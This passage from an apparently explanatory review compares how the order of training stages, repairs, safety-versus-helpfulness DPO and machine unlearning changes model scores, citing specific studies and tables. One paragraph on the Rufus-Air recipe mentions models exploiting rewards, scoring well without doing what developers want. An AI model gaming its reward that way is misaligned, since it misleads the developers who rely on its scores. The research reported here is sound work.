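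Liu and colleagues ran only one order for each model, with one seed, so the experiment cannot measure an order gap. The score for Llama's second repair fell from 87% to 79%, but that could be because the repair came early or because that pattern is easily disturbed. Repairing the patterns in reverse order would help separate these explanations. No repairs followed the final pattern in each sequence, so its score does not measure retention.

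Comparing the "alone" column with the next one hints at rigidity in one case and a benefit from earlier repairs in another. Qwen3's fifth pattern reached 76% when repaired in the sequence, 15 points lower than when repaired alone, while its fourth reached 94%, 18 points higher. With only one run, either difference could be due to chance in the search for rows.

The experiment also used a fixed list of patterns and did not search for new ones after each repair. In broader tests after the five repairs, Llama's score on MATH-500, a harder mathematics test, fell from 48% to 42%, and its average on eight other tests fell by two points. Qwen3's MATH-500 score did not change, and its average fell by 0.4 points. A developer looking for the next failure to fix might have added harder mathematics to Llama's list but not to Qwen3's.

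### When to gather failures before fixing them

An early experiment suggests that grouping failures of the same type helps. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduced Arachne, which searches for new values for a few weights in a classifier's last layer. It favours changes that correct the model's answers on the failed images while preserving its answers on 200 images it already gets right.

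Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne either five failures of one type, such as cats classified as dogs, or five chosen at random. On a set of photographs with ten classes, it corrected 34 to 49% of the failures when they shared a type and 18% when they were mixed. On pictures of clothing, it corrected 19 to 36% and 17%. Repairs of mixed failures also involved a wider range of weights, but overall accuracy was about the same. The results show that failures of the same type are better to group, but the researchers did not test whether fixing five failures together works better than fixing them one after another.

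Their cat-and-dog repair also shows why a group should sometimes include the opposite error. On new photographs, it corrected about 90 cats on average but broke about 51 dogs, mainly because the model became more willing to call an animal a cat. Across all ten classes, it corrected 106 images and broke 98. If the developer had repaired only the cats, she could well have had to repair the dogs next. Repairing both together would make the method search for a change that works for both.

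Collecting failures to fix together makes most sense when they compete in this way or are shortcuts to the same answer. In Alavi's bird experiment, treating both shortcuts avoided the losses caused by treating only one. Li and colleagues also recommend treating several shortcuts together, and developers can apply this approach more generally. When failures are largely separate, as the patterns in RESCUE seem to be, developers have less reason to delay an urgent fix until they find other failures.

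Repairing a varied group of errors may also improve the model more broadly. When Liu and colleagues repaired a mixed collection of Qwen3's errors together, its GSM8K score rose from 80% to 91%, whereas making the five repairs one after another left it at 80%. Llama's score rose from 73% to 77% with the mixed collection and to 76% with the successive repairs. But the mixed collection contained a wider variety of questions, and that alone could explain the larger gain on Qwen3.

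A developer can only fix failures together if she has found them. When Alavi treated four of eight shortcuts together, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) identifies the same weakness in the usual tests, which check whether a model still relies on known shortcuts but not whether it has switched to an unknown one.

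## Does the order of whole training stages matter?

A training stage can change much more of a model than an edit can, because it may add or repair an ability as broad as mathematical reasoning. Researchers have trained models on two or three stages in every possible order. Changing the order shifted scores by more than ten points for some combinations of stages and made almost no difference for others. Different companies put their stages in conflicting orders, and they often explain their choices more thoroughly than they test them.

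### Two reasoning stages in both orders

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights and no training beyond pretraining. They gave it stages of reinforcement learning, each on 5,000 problems from one of four domains:

- mathematics, tested on the 500 problems of a collection called MATH500;
- science, tested on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions;
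- logic, in the form of riddles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie;
- puzzles of 36 other types.

They trained with GRPO, which scores each attempt at a problem against the average of several attempts. They tried all six pairs of domains in both orders. In the table, "alone" means the model trained only on the domain tested, and the last two columns show whether that domain came first or second in a sequence of two. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

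| Domain tested | Other stage | Alone | Trained first | Trained second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Science | 82.8 | 83.3 | 77.8 |
| Science | Mathematics | 38.3 | 25.4 | 40.8 |
| Mathematics | Logic | 82.8 | 82.2 | 82.9 |
| Logic | Mathematics | 88.1 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| Mathematics | Puzzles | 82.8 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Puzzles | Mathematics | 20.2 | 19.7 | 18.5 |
| Science | Logic | 38.3 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
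| Logic | Science | 88.1 | 83.0 | 80.5 |
| Science | Puzzles | 38.3 | 37.5 | 39.0 |
| Puzzles | Science | 20.2 | 19.1 | 21.9 |
| Logic | Puzzles | 88.1 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| Puzzles | Logic | 20.2 | 20.5 | 20.3 |

Order made a large difference to only one pair, mathematics and science. Training on mathematics first raised the final mathematics score by 5.5 points and the science score by 15.4, compared with training on science first. Recency can't explain the gain in mathematics, because the model did better at mathematics when it had trained on it less recently. Training on science first caused both forgetting and rigidity, while training on mathematics first caused neither. In the science-first order, science ended 12.9 points below its score when trained alone, and mathematics ended 5.0 points below its own.

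In the other five pairs, no score differed by more than 2.8 points between the two orders. Some of these stages still lowered each other's scores. Logic lost 5.1 points when science followed it and 7.6 points when science came first, so the 2.5-point difference between the two orders was smaller than either loss.

Yang and colleagues do not explain why mathematics and science are so sensitive to order. The GPQA scores suggest that answer format could play a part. Each question has four options, so guessing would get about 25% right, but the model scored only about 10% at the start of training. Many of its early responses probably contained no usable answer, and some of the gain from science training probably came from learning to give one. Mathematics training after science lowered the score to 25.4%, perhaps partly by changing how the model presented its answers.

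### Three stages in all six orders

Yang and colleagues then trained models on three domains in all six orders and compared them with a model trained on a mixture of the three. They did this for two sets of domains. The first was mathematics, science and puzzles.

| Order | Mathematics | Science | Puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, mathematics, science | 82.8 | 39.3 | 19.0 | 47.0 |
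| Mathematics, puzzles, science | 81.8 | 39.4 | 18.9 | 46.7 |
| Mathematics, science, puzzles | 80.5 | 37.0 | 17.1 | 44.8 |
| Puzzles, science, mathematics | 79.7 | 32.4 | 17.7 | 43.3 |
| Science, puzzles, mathematics | 78.0 | 30.2 | 20.1 | 42.8 |
| Science, mathematics, puzzles | 77.7 | 26.3 | 20.2 | 41.4 |
| Mixed | 79.9 | 41.6 | 21.4 | 47.7 |

The second set had logic in place of puzzles.

| Order | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
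|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, mathematics, science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 69.3 |
| Mathematics, logic, science | 82.6 | 35.9 | 83.0 | 67.1 |
| Mathematics, science, logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 65.6 |
| Logic, science, mathematics | 77.0 | 29.3 | 81.7 | 62.7 |
| Science, logic, mathematics | 78.0 | 30.4 | 76.2 | 61.5 |
| Science, mathematics, logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| Mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

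(For the best order in the second set, the paper prints an average of 69.99, but the three scores in that row average 69.33.)

The worst order in the second set was science, mathematics, logic, with an average of 56.3%. The best was the reverse order, which averaged 13 points higher. Most of the difference came from logic, which scored 63.8% in the worst order even though the model had just finished training on it. A model trained only on logic scored 88.1% on it. Averaged over both orders of the other two domains, the logic score was 84.5% when logic came first, 79.6% when it came second and 69.9% when it came last, so saving logic for last to protect it from forgetting would have lowered its score.

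Logic lost 0.3 points when mathematics came before it and 7.6 points when science did. When science and then mathematics came before it, logic lost 24.3 points, about three times the 7.9-point sum of the separate losses. Testing stages two at a time can therefore miss much of what happens in a longer sequence.

Yang and colleagues' published configuration lists a single random seed, and they report no repeats or error bars. The advantage of putting mathematics before science is still unlikely to be chance. In both sets, all three orders with mathematics before science have higher averages than all three with science first. If order had no effect and the runs were independent, this would happen one time in 20 for a single set and one time in 400 for both. Differences of a point or two are much less certain, since one point on MATH500 is only five problems.

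Mixed training had the highest average in both sets, although its lead of 0.6 points over the best order in the first set is too small to rely on. It gave the best scores in science, logic and puzzles, but not in mathematics. The paper describes 15 passes through the data, but the published configuration lists six, so it is unclear whether the mixed and sequential runs received the same amount of training.

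Other researchers found that mixing worsens some results. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), a model of similar size trained on four domains together did worse than copies each trained on a single domain. Cai and colleagues compared mixed and sequential training over the same number of steps and found that mixed training generally gave higher chat scores but lower mathematics scores.

### Helpfulness and safety in both orders

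Developers also have to decide whether to train a model to be helpful before or after they train it to be safe. Most direct tests of this use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. For each pair, DPO minimises

−log σ(β[(log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)) − (log π_ref(y⁺) − log π_ref(y⁻))]).

Here y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ the worse one, π is the probability the model gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's rises relative to the same ratio under the reference model. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference. In a sequence of stages, the reference for the second stage is usually the model that the first stage produced.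 Swapping the stages therefore changes both the model the second stage starts from and the reference that limits how far it moves.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested both orders on agents, models that act by using tools. One task asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. An unsafe agent guesses a dose and enters it in the patient's record, while a safe one asks. Plaut collected 3,888 attempts at 144 such tasks, and two language models scored each attempt for safety and helpfulness. Plaut used the scores to build preference pairs for training four models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Each model was trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half, with three seeds.

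Plaut measured how much of the first stage survived the second. For safety, the measure is

persistence = (S_SH − S_H) / (S_S − S_H),

where S_SH is the safety score after safety and then helpfulness training, S_H the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_S the score after safety training alone. Suppose helpfulness training alone gives 1.5, safety training alone gives 2.5, and the sequence gives 2.3. Persistence is then 0.8, meaning that 80% of the safety gain survived.

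In the experiment, an average of 84% of the safety gain remained after later helpfulness training at both values of β. When helpfulness training came first, only 11% of its gain remained after safety training at the smaller β and 4% at the larger one, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. Both orders therefore produced models fairly close to the one that had received only safety training. The two stages interfered strongly, but safety training had the greater influence on the final model in either order.

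This result differs from most findings on chat models, where further training easily erodes safety. Plaut stresses that the setting is different, because the original models already acted unsafely on these tasks and the requests were mostly legitimate. The helpfulness training may also have been ineffective for some general reason, which Plaut doubts but has not ruled out.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, ran DPO in both orders on four collections of preference data, using Llama 3.1. They scored each model on pairs of answers it had not trained on. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model preferred the better answer more strongly than it did before any of this training, so 50% means no overall change.

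| Data | Objective | Alone | Trained first | Trained second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 67.0 | 61.4 | 59.7 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 66.1 | 55.4 | 57.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.6 | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 67.3 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 86.1 | 80.1 | 83.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 66.0 | 57.0 | 59.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 85.1 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
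| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 82.4 | 84.1 | 86.0 |

No score differed by more than 3.8 points between orders. But on HH-RLHF, each objective lost 5.6 to 10.7 points in both orders. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness kept its score whether it was trained first or second, while helpfulness lost about nine points, much as in Plaut's experiment. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this difference to the much stronger training signal for harmlessness in that dataset. On UltraFeedback, the two objectives helped each other in both orders.

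The second stage's gradients were almost perpendicular to the first objective's in all eight runs, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. A developer who looked only for opposing gradients would have found no conflict, even in the runs where the first objective lost ten points. The experiment used one seed and measured the probabilities of prewritten answers instead of answers the models wrote themselves.

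Averaging scores across objectives can also hide the effect of training order. *OrthAlign* (2025) describes its method for keeping harmlessness and helpfulness from interfering as robust to training order because the average score changed little. With harmlessness first, the model gave harmless answers 88.1% of the time and won 71.1% of helpfulness comparisons. With helpfulness first, the figures were 92.7% and 61.9%. The averages differ by only 2.3 points, but the helpfulness win rates differ by 9.2. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about its own method from averages of 86.3% with harmlessness first and 82.1% with helpfulness first.

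### A comparison that did not control the order

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) compared three arrangements of the same safety training data for Arabic language models. The data consisted of 10,000 preference pairs for harmful requests and 10,000 for harmless ones, arranged in files with the harmless requests first, the harmful requests first, or the two interleaved. In one series of DPO runs on four models, refusal rates differed between arrangements by at most 0.5 percentage points for harmless requests and 0.9 for harmful ones.

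But the training software reshuffled the examples by default, so the models did not necessarily see them in the order of the files. If the software mixed all three files thoroughly, we would expect similar scores whether or not order matters. Zbib and colleagues point this out, call the comparison a null result, and make no claim about the effect of order.

Shuffling doesn't explain all their results. In another series of DPO runs, a Llama model refused 29.5% of harmless requests after training on the file that put harmless requests first, and 74.8% after training on the file that put harmful ones first. In supervised fine-tuning with one mixture of examples, the ALLaM model refused between 12.2% and 23.2% of harmless requests, depending on the file. When Zbib and colleagues repeated selected fine-tuning runs with three seeds, the standard deviation of this rate was at most 0.57 percentage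 points. Most of the runs that differed used only one seed, so the study can't show whether order, chance or something else in the set-up caused the differences. A proper test of order would shuffle examples only within each block and record the order in which the model saw them.

### How developers choose an order

In reports on their own models, developers give many reasons for the order they chose but few comparisons with other orders. NVIDIA trains its Nemotron-Cascade models mostly on one domain at a time. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, in which reinforcement learning starts with human preferences, then moves to instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. The order runs from general to specialised so that general training does not overwrite specialised skills. The preference stage also makes answers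 shorter and less repetitive, which leaves more room for reasoning within a length limit.

Training on one domain at a time also has practical advantages. A program can check a mathematics answer much faster than it can run and test code, so a batch containing both has to wait for the code tests to finish. Separate stages avoid this delay and let developers choose the learning rate and other settings for each domain.

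Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning resists forgetting better than supervised fine-tuning. The model produces its own training examples, so old behaviour keeps appearing and earning rewards as long as it remains useful. The training also rewards good results instead of forcing the model to copy particular words. Different domains often reward similar qualities, such as accuracy, although forgetting can still occur when rewards conflict, as when one stage rewards short answers and another rewards detailed ones. Wang and colleagues also kept the prompts of different stages as separate as they could. They tested part of this measure in early experiments, where leaving mathematics prompts in the preference stage lowered a mathematics score by 2%.

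They also tested the models after each stage and found that later stages rarely lowered earlier scores. The main exception was instruction following, which got worse during the preference stage and recovered in the next one. Over the whole process, the 14-billion-weight model rose from 63.1% to 74.6% on a programming test and from 81.1% to 83.3% on competition mathematics. These tests are good evidence that this sequence caused little forgetting, but they don't show that a different order would have caused more.

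Reinforcement learning does not always prevent forgetting. The models in *When Domains Interact* were also trained with GRPO, yet their science scores fell by 12.9 points when training on mathematics followed training on science. One possible reason for the difference is that the Nemotron models first went through extensive supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning had less to change.

NVIDIA reversed the first two stages in its next version. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* that the best order is "not a universal constant" but depends on how a given model behaves and learns. Preference training had damaged instruction following in the first version, but it had a negligible effect in the second, where it used a different kind of reward model. Instruction-following training could lower preference scores in the second version, so Yang, Liu and colleagues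 put it first and let the later preference stage recover them.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), another published training recipe, orders its stages by how easily a model could exploit their rewards, meaning score well without doing what the developer wants. Mathematics and code come first because a program can check the answers. Instruction following also comes early because its target is close to what the model already does. Human preferences come last because a reward model's judgement of quality is easier to exploit. The developers acknowledge that this order worked but that they did not show it to be optimal. It also reflects their computing budget.

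### Recovering lost skills between stages

As NVIDIA added more kinds of training, ordering the stages no longer prevented all forgetting. Yang, Liu and colleagues report that some stages made the model's reasoning shorter and its outputs less varied, which could make it worse at mathematics. They therefore added a stage of distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs or probabilities of another model, the teacher. The teachers were earlier versions of the same model or versions that had branched off from it. For mathematics, the teacher was the model before any reinforcement learning.

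The student writes its own answer, and the teacher judges each token. The training signal for a token is

a = log p_teacher − log p_student,

where the two values of p are the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave to that token. If the teacher gave it 0.6 and the student 0.3, the signal is 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gave it only 0.1, the signal is −1.10, and training makes it less likely. The signal shrinks towards zero as the student comes to agree with the teacher. Because every token receives its own signal, the student gets much more information than from a single reward for the whole answer.

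In a test on mathematics alone, distillation raised the competition score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, back to the teacher's level. GRPO reached 91.0% after 25 steps. On ArenaHard, a test of how well a model's answers satisfy users, 52 steps of distillation raised the score on difficult prompts from 71.5 to 85.5. Ordinary preference training reached 80.7 after 160 steps.

These comparisons show that distillation can restore skills quickly. A developer who saves a copy of the model after each stage can therefore undo some of the harm that a poor order causes. Nobody has shown that distillation would bring models from different orders to the same result, and the teachers depend on the order that produced them. After distillation, the model also goes through a preference stage and then three more stages of reinforcement learning, and those last three could cause new losses.

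### Mixing domains within each stage

NVIDIA mixes domains when they don't seem to conflict. The second stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2 combines science questions, tool use and answers in a fixed format. Yang, Liu and colleagues saw no drop in their test scores during this stage, and the three kinds of task take about the same time to generate and check.

MiniMax, another AI company, mixes reasoning, coding, agent tasks and general requests in every stage of reinforcement learning for its M2 model. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives two reasons for this: training only on agent tasks risks the loss of general abilities, and training on domains one after another erodes earlier gains. Its explanation doesn't compare mixed training with a sequential run, so it doesn't show how much mixing helped.

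MiniMax's training still has an order. Later stages contain more coding and agent tasks and less reasoning and general material, and their problems are harder and their texts longer. Reversing this order could change the results, even though every domain is present throughout.

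## Does order matter when the fix is to make a model forget?

Order can affect unlearning in two ways. The order in which a model learned its material can change what happens when a developer later removes some of it, and the order in which the developer removes several items can change how well each removal works and whether it lasts. The evidence is stronger for learning order because it includes a proof for a simple kind of model and experiments on language models. Most tests of removal order can't separate the effect of order from chance.

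### The ideal of a retrained model

Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have their personal data erased. The surest way to remove data from a model is to train a new one without it. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) judge unlearning by comparing it with such retraining. Because each training run produces a slightly different model, they define unlearning as exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining without the forget set (the data to be removed).

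Because retraining takes so much compute, developers rely on approximations. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser standard called retrain equivalence. An unlearned model meets it if the average squared difference between its predictions and the retrained model's on a test set stays within a chosen tolerance.

The simplest approximation is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the forget set:

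θ_new = θ + η ∇L(θ),

where L is the loss on the forget set. Each step makes the model worse at reproducing those data. Yu and colleagues call a method local if, like this one, it uses only gradients computed on the forget set. Local methods are cheap, and they work even when the rest of the training data is no longer available. But they apply the same rule to every model, whatever route its training took.

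### Why gradient ascent enlarges an order gap

Yu and colleagues prove that this causes trouble in a model simple enough to analyse exactly. It is a linear model with more weights than training examples, and it learns two datasets, A and B, in two stages. Each stage chooses the weights that minimise

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²,

where X holds the inputs, y the desired outputs and θ_prev the weights from the previous stage. The first term rewards a good fit to the new data, and the second keeps the weights close to where they were. Statisticians call this ridge regression. Unless the data line up by coincidence, A then B gives different weights from B then A.

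Both models then unlearn the same forget set, which has k examples with inputs X_U and outputs y_U. One step of gradient ascent is

θ_new = θ + (2η/k) X_Uᵀ(X_Uθ − y_U).

Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels y_U. If Δ₀ is the order gap in the weights before unlearning, the gap after t steps is

Δ_t = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) X_UᵀX_U.

M has a positive eigenvalue λ in every direction that the forget set uses, so each step of gradient ascent multiplies the gap in that direction by 1 + λ. The gap stays the same in all other directions. Ordinary training on the same data would replace I + M with I − M and shrink the gap, which is why 50 steps on fix B left so little of fix A in the earlier one-weight example.

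In the earlier example with two weights, A requires x = 1 and B requires x + y = 0. When μ is very small, the training stages match the projections, so training on A then B ends at (0.5, −0.5), and training on B then A ends at (1, 0). Suppose the developer now wants to remove A. A model retrained on B alone would stay at the starting point, (0, 0), so the target for x is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient ascent on the loss (x − 1)² multiplies the error x − 1 by 1.2.

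| Steps of gradient ascent | x after A then B | x after B then A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 10 | −2.10 | 1.00 | 3.10 |
| 20 | −18.17 | 1.00 | 19.17 |

The model that learned A first passes close to the target after four steps and then overshoots. The model that learned A last doesn't move, because it fits A perfectly and its gradient is zero. With a larger μ it would fit A slightly less well and start to move, but much later than the other model. No single number of steps brings both models to the target.

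The general theorem states that after enough steps the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is at least

c(1 + ρ)²ᵗ,

where c and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data, the learning rate and the initial gap. If both models were within a tolerance ε of the same retrained model, they would be within 4ε of each other. Once the difference exceeds 4ε, at least one of them must have missed.

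The theorem covers only methods that use the forget set alone, and its proof deals only with gradient ascent in linear models. It does not apply to methods that also use the retained data, that prepare for deletions during the original training, or that offer guarantees but need more access to the model or data. Yu and colleagues conclude that a developer must give up retrain equivalence, use a method that isn't local, or use one that requires knowing the model's history.

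Gradient ascent enlarges any difference in the directions the forget set uses, including one that comes from random seeds rather than order. In ridge regression, order is the only source of difference because each stage has an exact solution, but in language models both order and seeds contribute. The theorem also doesn't cover the first few steps, and developers usually stop early because long gradient ascent ruins a model.

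### A safety stage in four positions

To see what happens within a few steps, Yu and colleagues trained five language models with 1 to 14 billion weights on four stages:

- 4,000 examples of following instructions;
- 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors, from a dataset called TOFU;
- 8,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K;
- 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests, each beginning with an apology.

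They made four versions of each model, with the safety stage first, second, third or last. The other three stages always came in the same order, so the target for unlearning, a model retrained without the safety data, was the same in all four cases. They then made each version unlearn the safety data. They chose the safety stage because it was realistic and had an effect they could measure, though nobody would normally want to remove a model's refusals.

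The forget score is the fall in the average log-probability of the standard refusal and 20 rephrasings of it. The table gives this score after one pass of gradient ascent through the safety data, about 35 steps.

| Model | Safety first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | 7.9 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 14.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
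| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | −0.9 |

In every row, the model that had learned the safety data last forgot the least of it. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. The scores are logarithms, so the differences are large. For the Llama model with 8 billion weights, a fall of 14.9 divides a probability by nearly three million, and a fall of 2.9 divides it by about 19. In the largest Qwen model, refusals even became slightly more likely. The two largest models used half the learning rate of the others, which helps explain their low scores.

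The researchers repeated the test with two other local methods, NPO and SimNPO, which resemble gradient ascent but slow down as the unwanted response becomes less likely. The recency effect appeared in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Both exceptions were Qwen models unlearned with SimNPO. In the model with 1.5 billion weights, the safety-first version forgot least (0.7, compared with 1.9 for safety-last). In the model with 14 billion, the safety-first and safety-second versions both forgot less than the safety-last version.

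Older material isn't always easier to remove. Among the first three positions, the Llama model with 8 billion weights forgot most when safety came first, while both Qwen models forgot least with that order.

Yu and colleagues suspect that a model fits its last stage especially closely, partly because the learning rate falls towards the end of training. A close fit gives a small gradient, as in the two-weight example, so unlearning starts slowly. This can't be the whole explanation, because two of the Llama models had versions that made almost identical predictions before unlearning but diverged once it began.

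The order also changed how unlearning affected other abilities. In the largest Qwen model, gradient ascent raised GSM8K accuracy by 5.9 percentage points when safety had come first and lowered it by 22.5 when safety had come third. Models that forgot slowly often kept more of their other knowledge, so some of these differences reflect how far unlearning had gone after a fixed number of steps. The differences might be smaller if a developer stopped each model at the same forget score. Speed doesn't explain all of them, because at a higher learning rate, the small Qwen model with safety last was the slowest to forget refusals and still lost the most knowledge about the fictional authors.

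Yu and colleagues had the resources to repeat the test with several seeds only for the small Qwen model. Across four seeds, the results were close together for the first few steps and then spread out, as we would expect from the theorem. The gaps between the first three positions in the other models could therefore be partly due to chance. The recency effect is much better supported, because it appeared across models and methods.

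### Removing a sentence or removing its meaning

The order of training can also determine whether a removal extends beyond the exact words in the forget set. Yu and colleagues wrote three responses to each of 40 unsafe prompts: a refusal and two differently worded openings that comply with the request. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on the three sets in all six orders, then used gradient ascent to remove one of the compliant wordings.

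In four of the six orders, only the targeted wording became less likely, so the model could still begin to answer the unsafe request with the other compliant wording. In the remaining two, the two in which the model had learned the targeted wording first, both compliant wordings became less likely than the refusal. This pattern is only suggestive, since the test used 40 prompts and one small model. But a developer who tested just the targeted wording would have judged all six removals successful.

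### Early tests of removal order

A developer with several items to remove can choose which to remove first. Zhao and colleagues tested an order based on memorisation. They scored each training image by how much more often a model predicts its given label when the image is in the training data than when it is not. A typical photograph of a cat scores near zero because the model would recognise it anyway, while a mislabelled photograph scores high because the model can only predict the wrong label by memorising it.

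Their forget set contained 3,000 images: the 1,000 with the lowest scores, the 1,000 closest to 0.5 and the 1,000 with the highest. They removed all 3,000 at once, in three random groups, or in three groups from low to high memorisation. They judged the result by a "tug-of-war" score,

(1 − d_forget)(1 − d_retain)(1 − d_test),

where each d is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model on one set of images. A perfect match scores 1. Differences of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03 give a score of 0.90. The table shows the results for a collection of photographs with ten classes.

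| Unlearning method | All at once | Random groups | Low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on retained images | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
| The same, with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 |
| Training on retained images plus gradient ascent | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| Training forgotten images with random labels | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |

The low-to-high groups did best with every method, and the same was true on a collection with 100 classes. But comparing them with a random split tests the effect of how the images are grouped, not the order of the groups. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same groups from high to low, the tug-of-war score was similar. The order did change the success of membership inference, an attack used to determine whether an image was in the training data. That difference may matter more than accuracy to someone who has asked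 for a photograph to be deleted.

Later removals sometimes improved the result by partly undoing an earlier one that had gone too far. The random-label method pushed accuracy on the least memorised images below the retrained model's, and the next two removals brought it back up.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Forgettability Sequence*, compared an order with its reverse. Their "hard-to-easy" order starts with examples on which the model has a low loss, which they call hard to forget, and finishes with high-loss examples. Despite its name, it runs in roughly the same direction as low-to-high memorisation. When they used gradient ascent to remove a tenth of the classes from four image collections, their order beat both its reverse and removal all at once. In some cases the reverse order was worse than using no order. On the collection with 100 classes, their order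 scored 0.72 on the tug-of-war measure, compared with 0.64 for removal all at once.

The two studies disagree about the effect of reversing the order, perhaps because of the methods they used. All of Zhao and colleagues' methods train on retained images, which pulls the model back towards a common target, while gradient ascent enlarges differences. Like the tests of edits sorted by difficulty, Chen and colleagues' comparison may not isolate the effect of order. As they describe their algorithm, each group contains the previous one, so the examples that come first also go through unlearning most often.

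### Five orders of deletion in an image generator

*Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-Based Regularization* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of order more directly. Diffusion models create an image by removing noise from random static, step by step. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, has memorised some of its training images and reproduces them when given their captions. The researchers made the model forget 30 such images one after another, in five different orders. They counted a removal as successful if, at the end of the sequence, none of 16 images generated from the caption was a copy and their average quality was acceptable.

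They compared two existing methods, SISS and ReTrack, with their own. The theorem does not cover any of the three methods because they also use retained images. The table gives the average success rate and its standard deviation across orders, and the results of a larger test with 48 images and three orders.

| Method | 30 images, five orders | 48 images, three orders |
|---|---|---|
| SISS | 74.67 ± 14.64% | 87.50 ± 4.17% |
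| ReTrack | 85.33 ± 9.31% | 91.67 ± 2.09% |
| Jeong and colleagues' method | 90.67 ± 2.79% | 98.61 ± 1.20% |

A standard deviation of 14.64 points across five results means that the best and worst were at least 26 points apart. With SISS, results therefore differed by about eight images out of 30 between the best and worst orders. The new method's results varied much less. But the spread also shrank in the larger test, even though that test involved more deletions, so we can't tell from these figures how big the effect of order is.

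Jeong and colleagues did not report repeated runs of the same order, which would show how much of the spread is chance. When they deleted 50 faces from a face-generating model in five different orders, the similarity between the deleted faces and the model's reconstructions had a standard deviation of 0.026 for SISS and 0.023 for ReTrack. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, kept the order fixed and changed only the seed. After 50 deletions, the standard deviations were 0.020 for SISS and 0.018 for ReTrack. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different settings, but chance alone could account for most of the variation between orders on faces.

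### Deleted images that come back

The order of deletions could matter because later ones can undo earlier ones. Kim and colleagues deleted up to 300 faces one after another and checked each face twice, immediately after its deletion and at the end. They counted a face as forgotten if the model's attempt to recover it had a similarity to the original below 0.7. The table shows the percentage of initially forgotten faces that had become recoverable by the end, averaged over three seeds.

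| Method | 50 deletions | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | 2.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| ReTrack | 2.2 | 3.3 | 10.2 | 49.8 |
| EraseDiff | 12.3 | 26.2 | 52.0 | 53.9 |
| LASTING (Kim and colleagues' method) | 0.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

Later training never used the deleted faces, so the information needed to recover them must have stayed in the model's weights. A test right after deletion did not detect it, as tests can miss other traces of training.

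As with edits, the earliest deletions must survive the most later ones, so order could decide whose images are at risk. These runs don't measure that, because every seed used the same order, but they do show that chance can have a large effect. For another method, the share of faces that returned after 300 deletions had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points across the three seeds. The result also depends on when the model is checked. In one SISS run, 29 of 298 forgotten faces were recoverable at the end, but another 41 had come back at some point and disappeared again.

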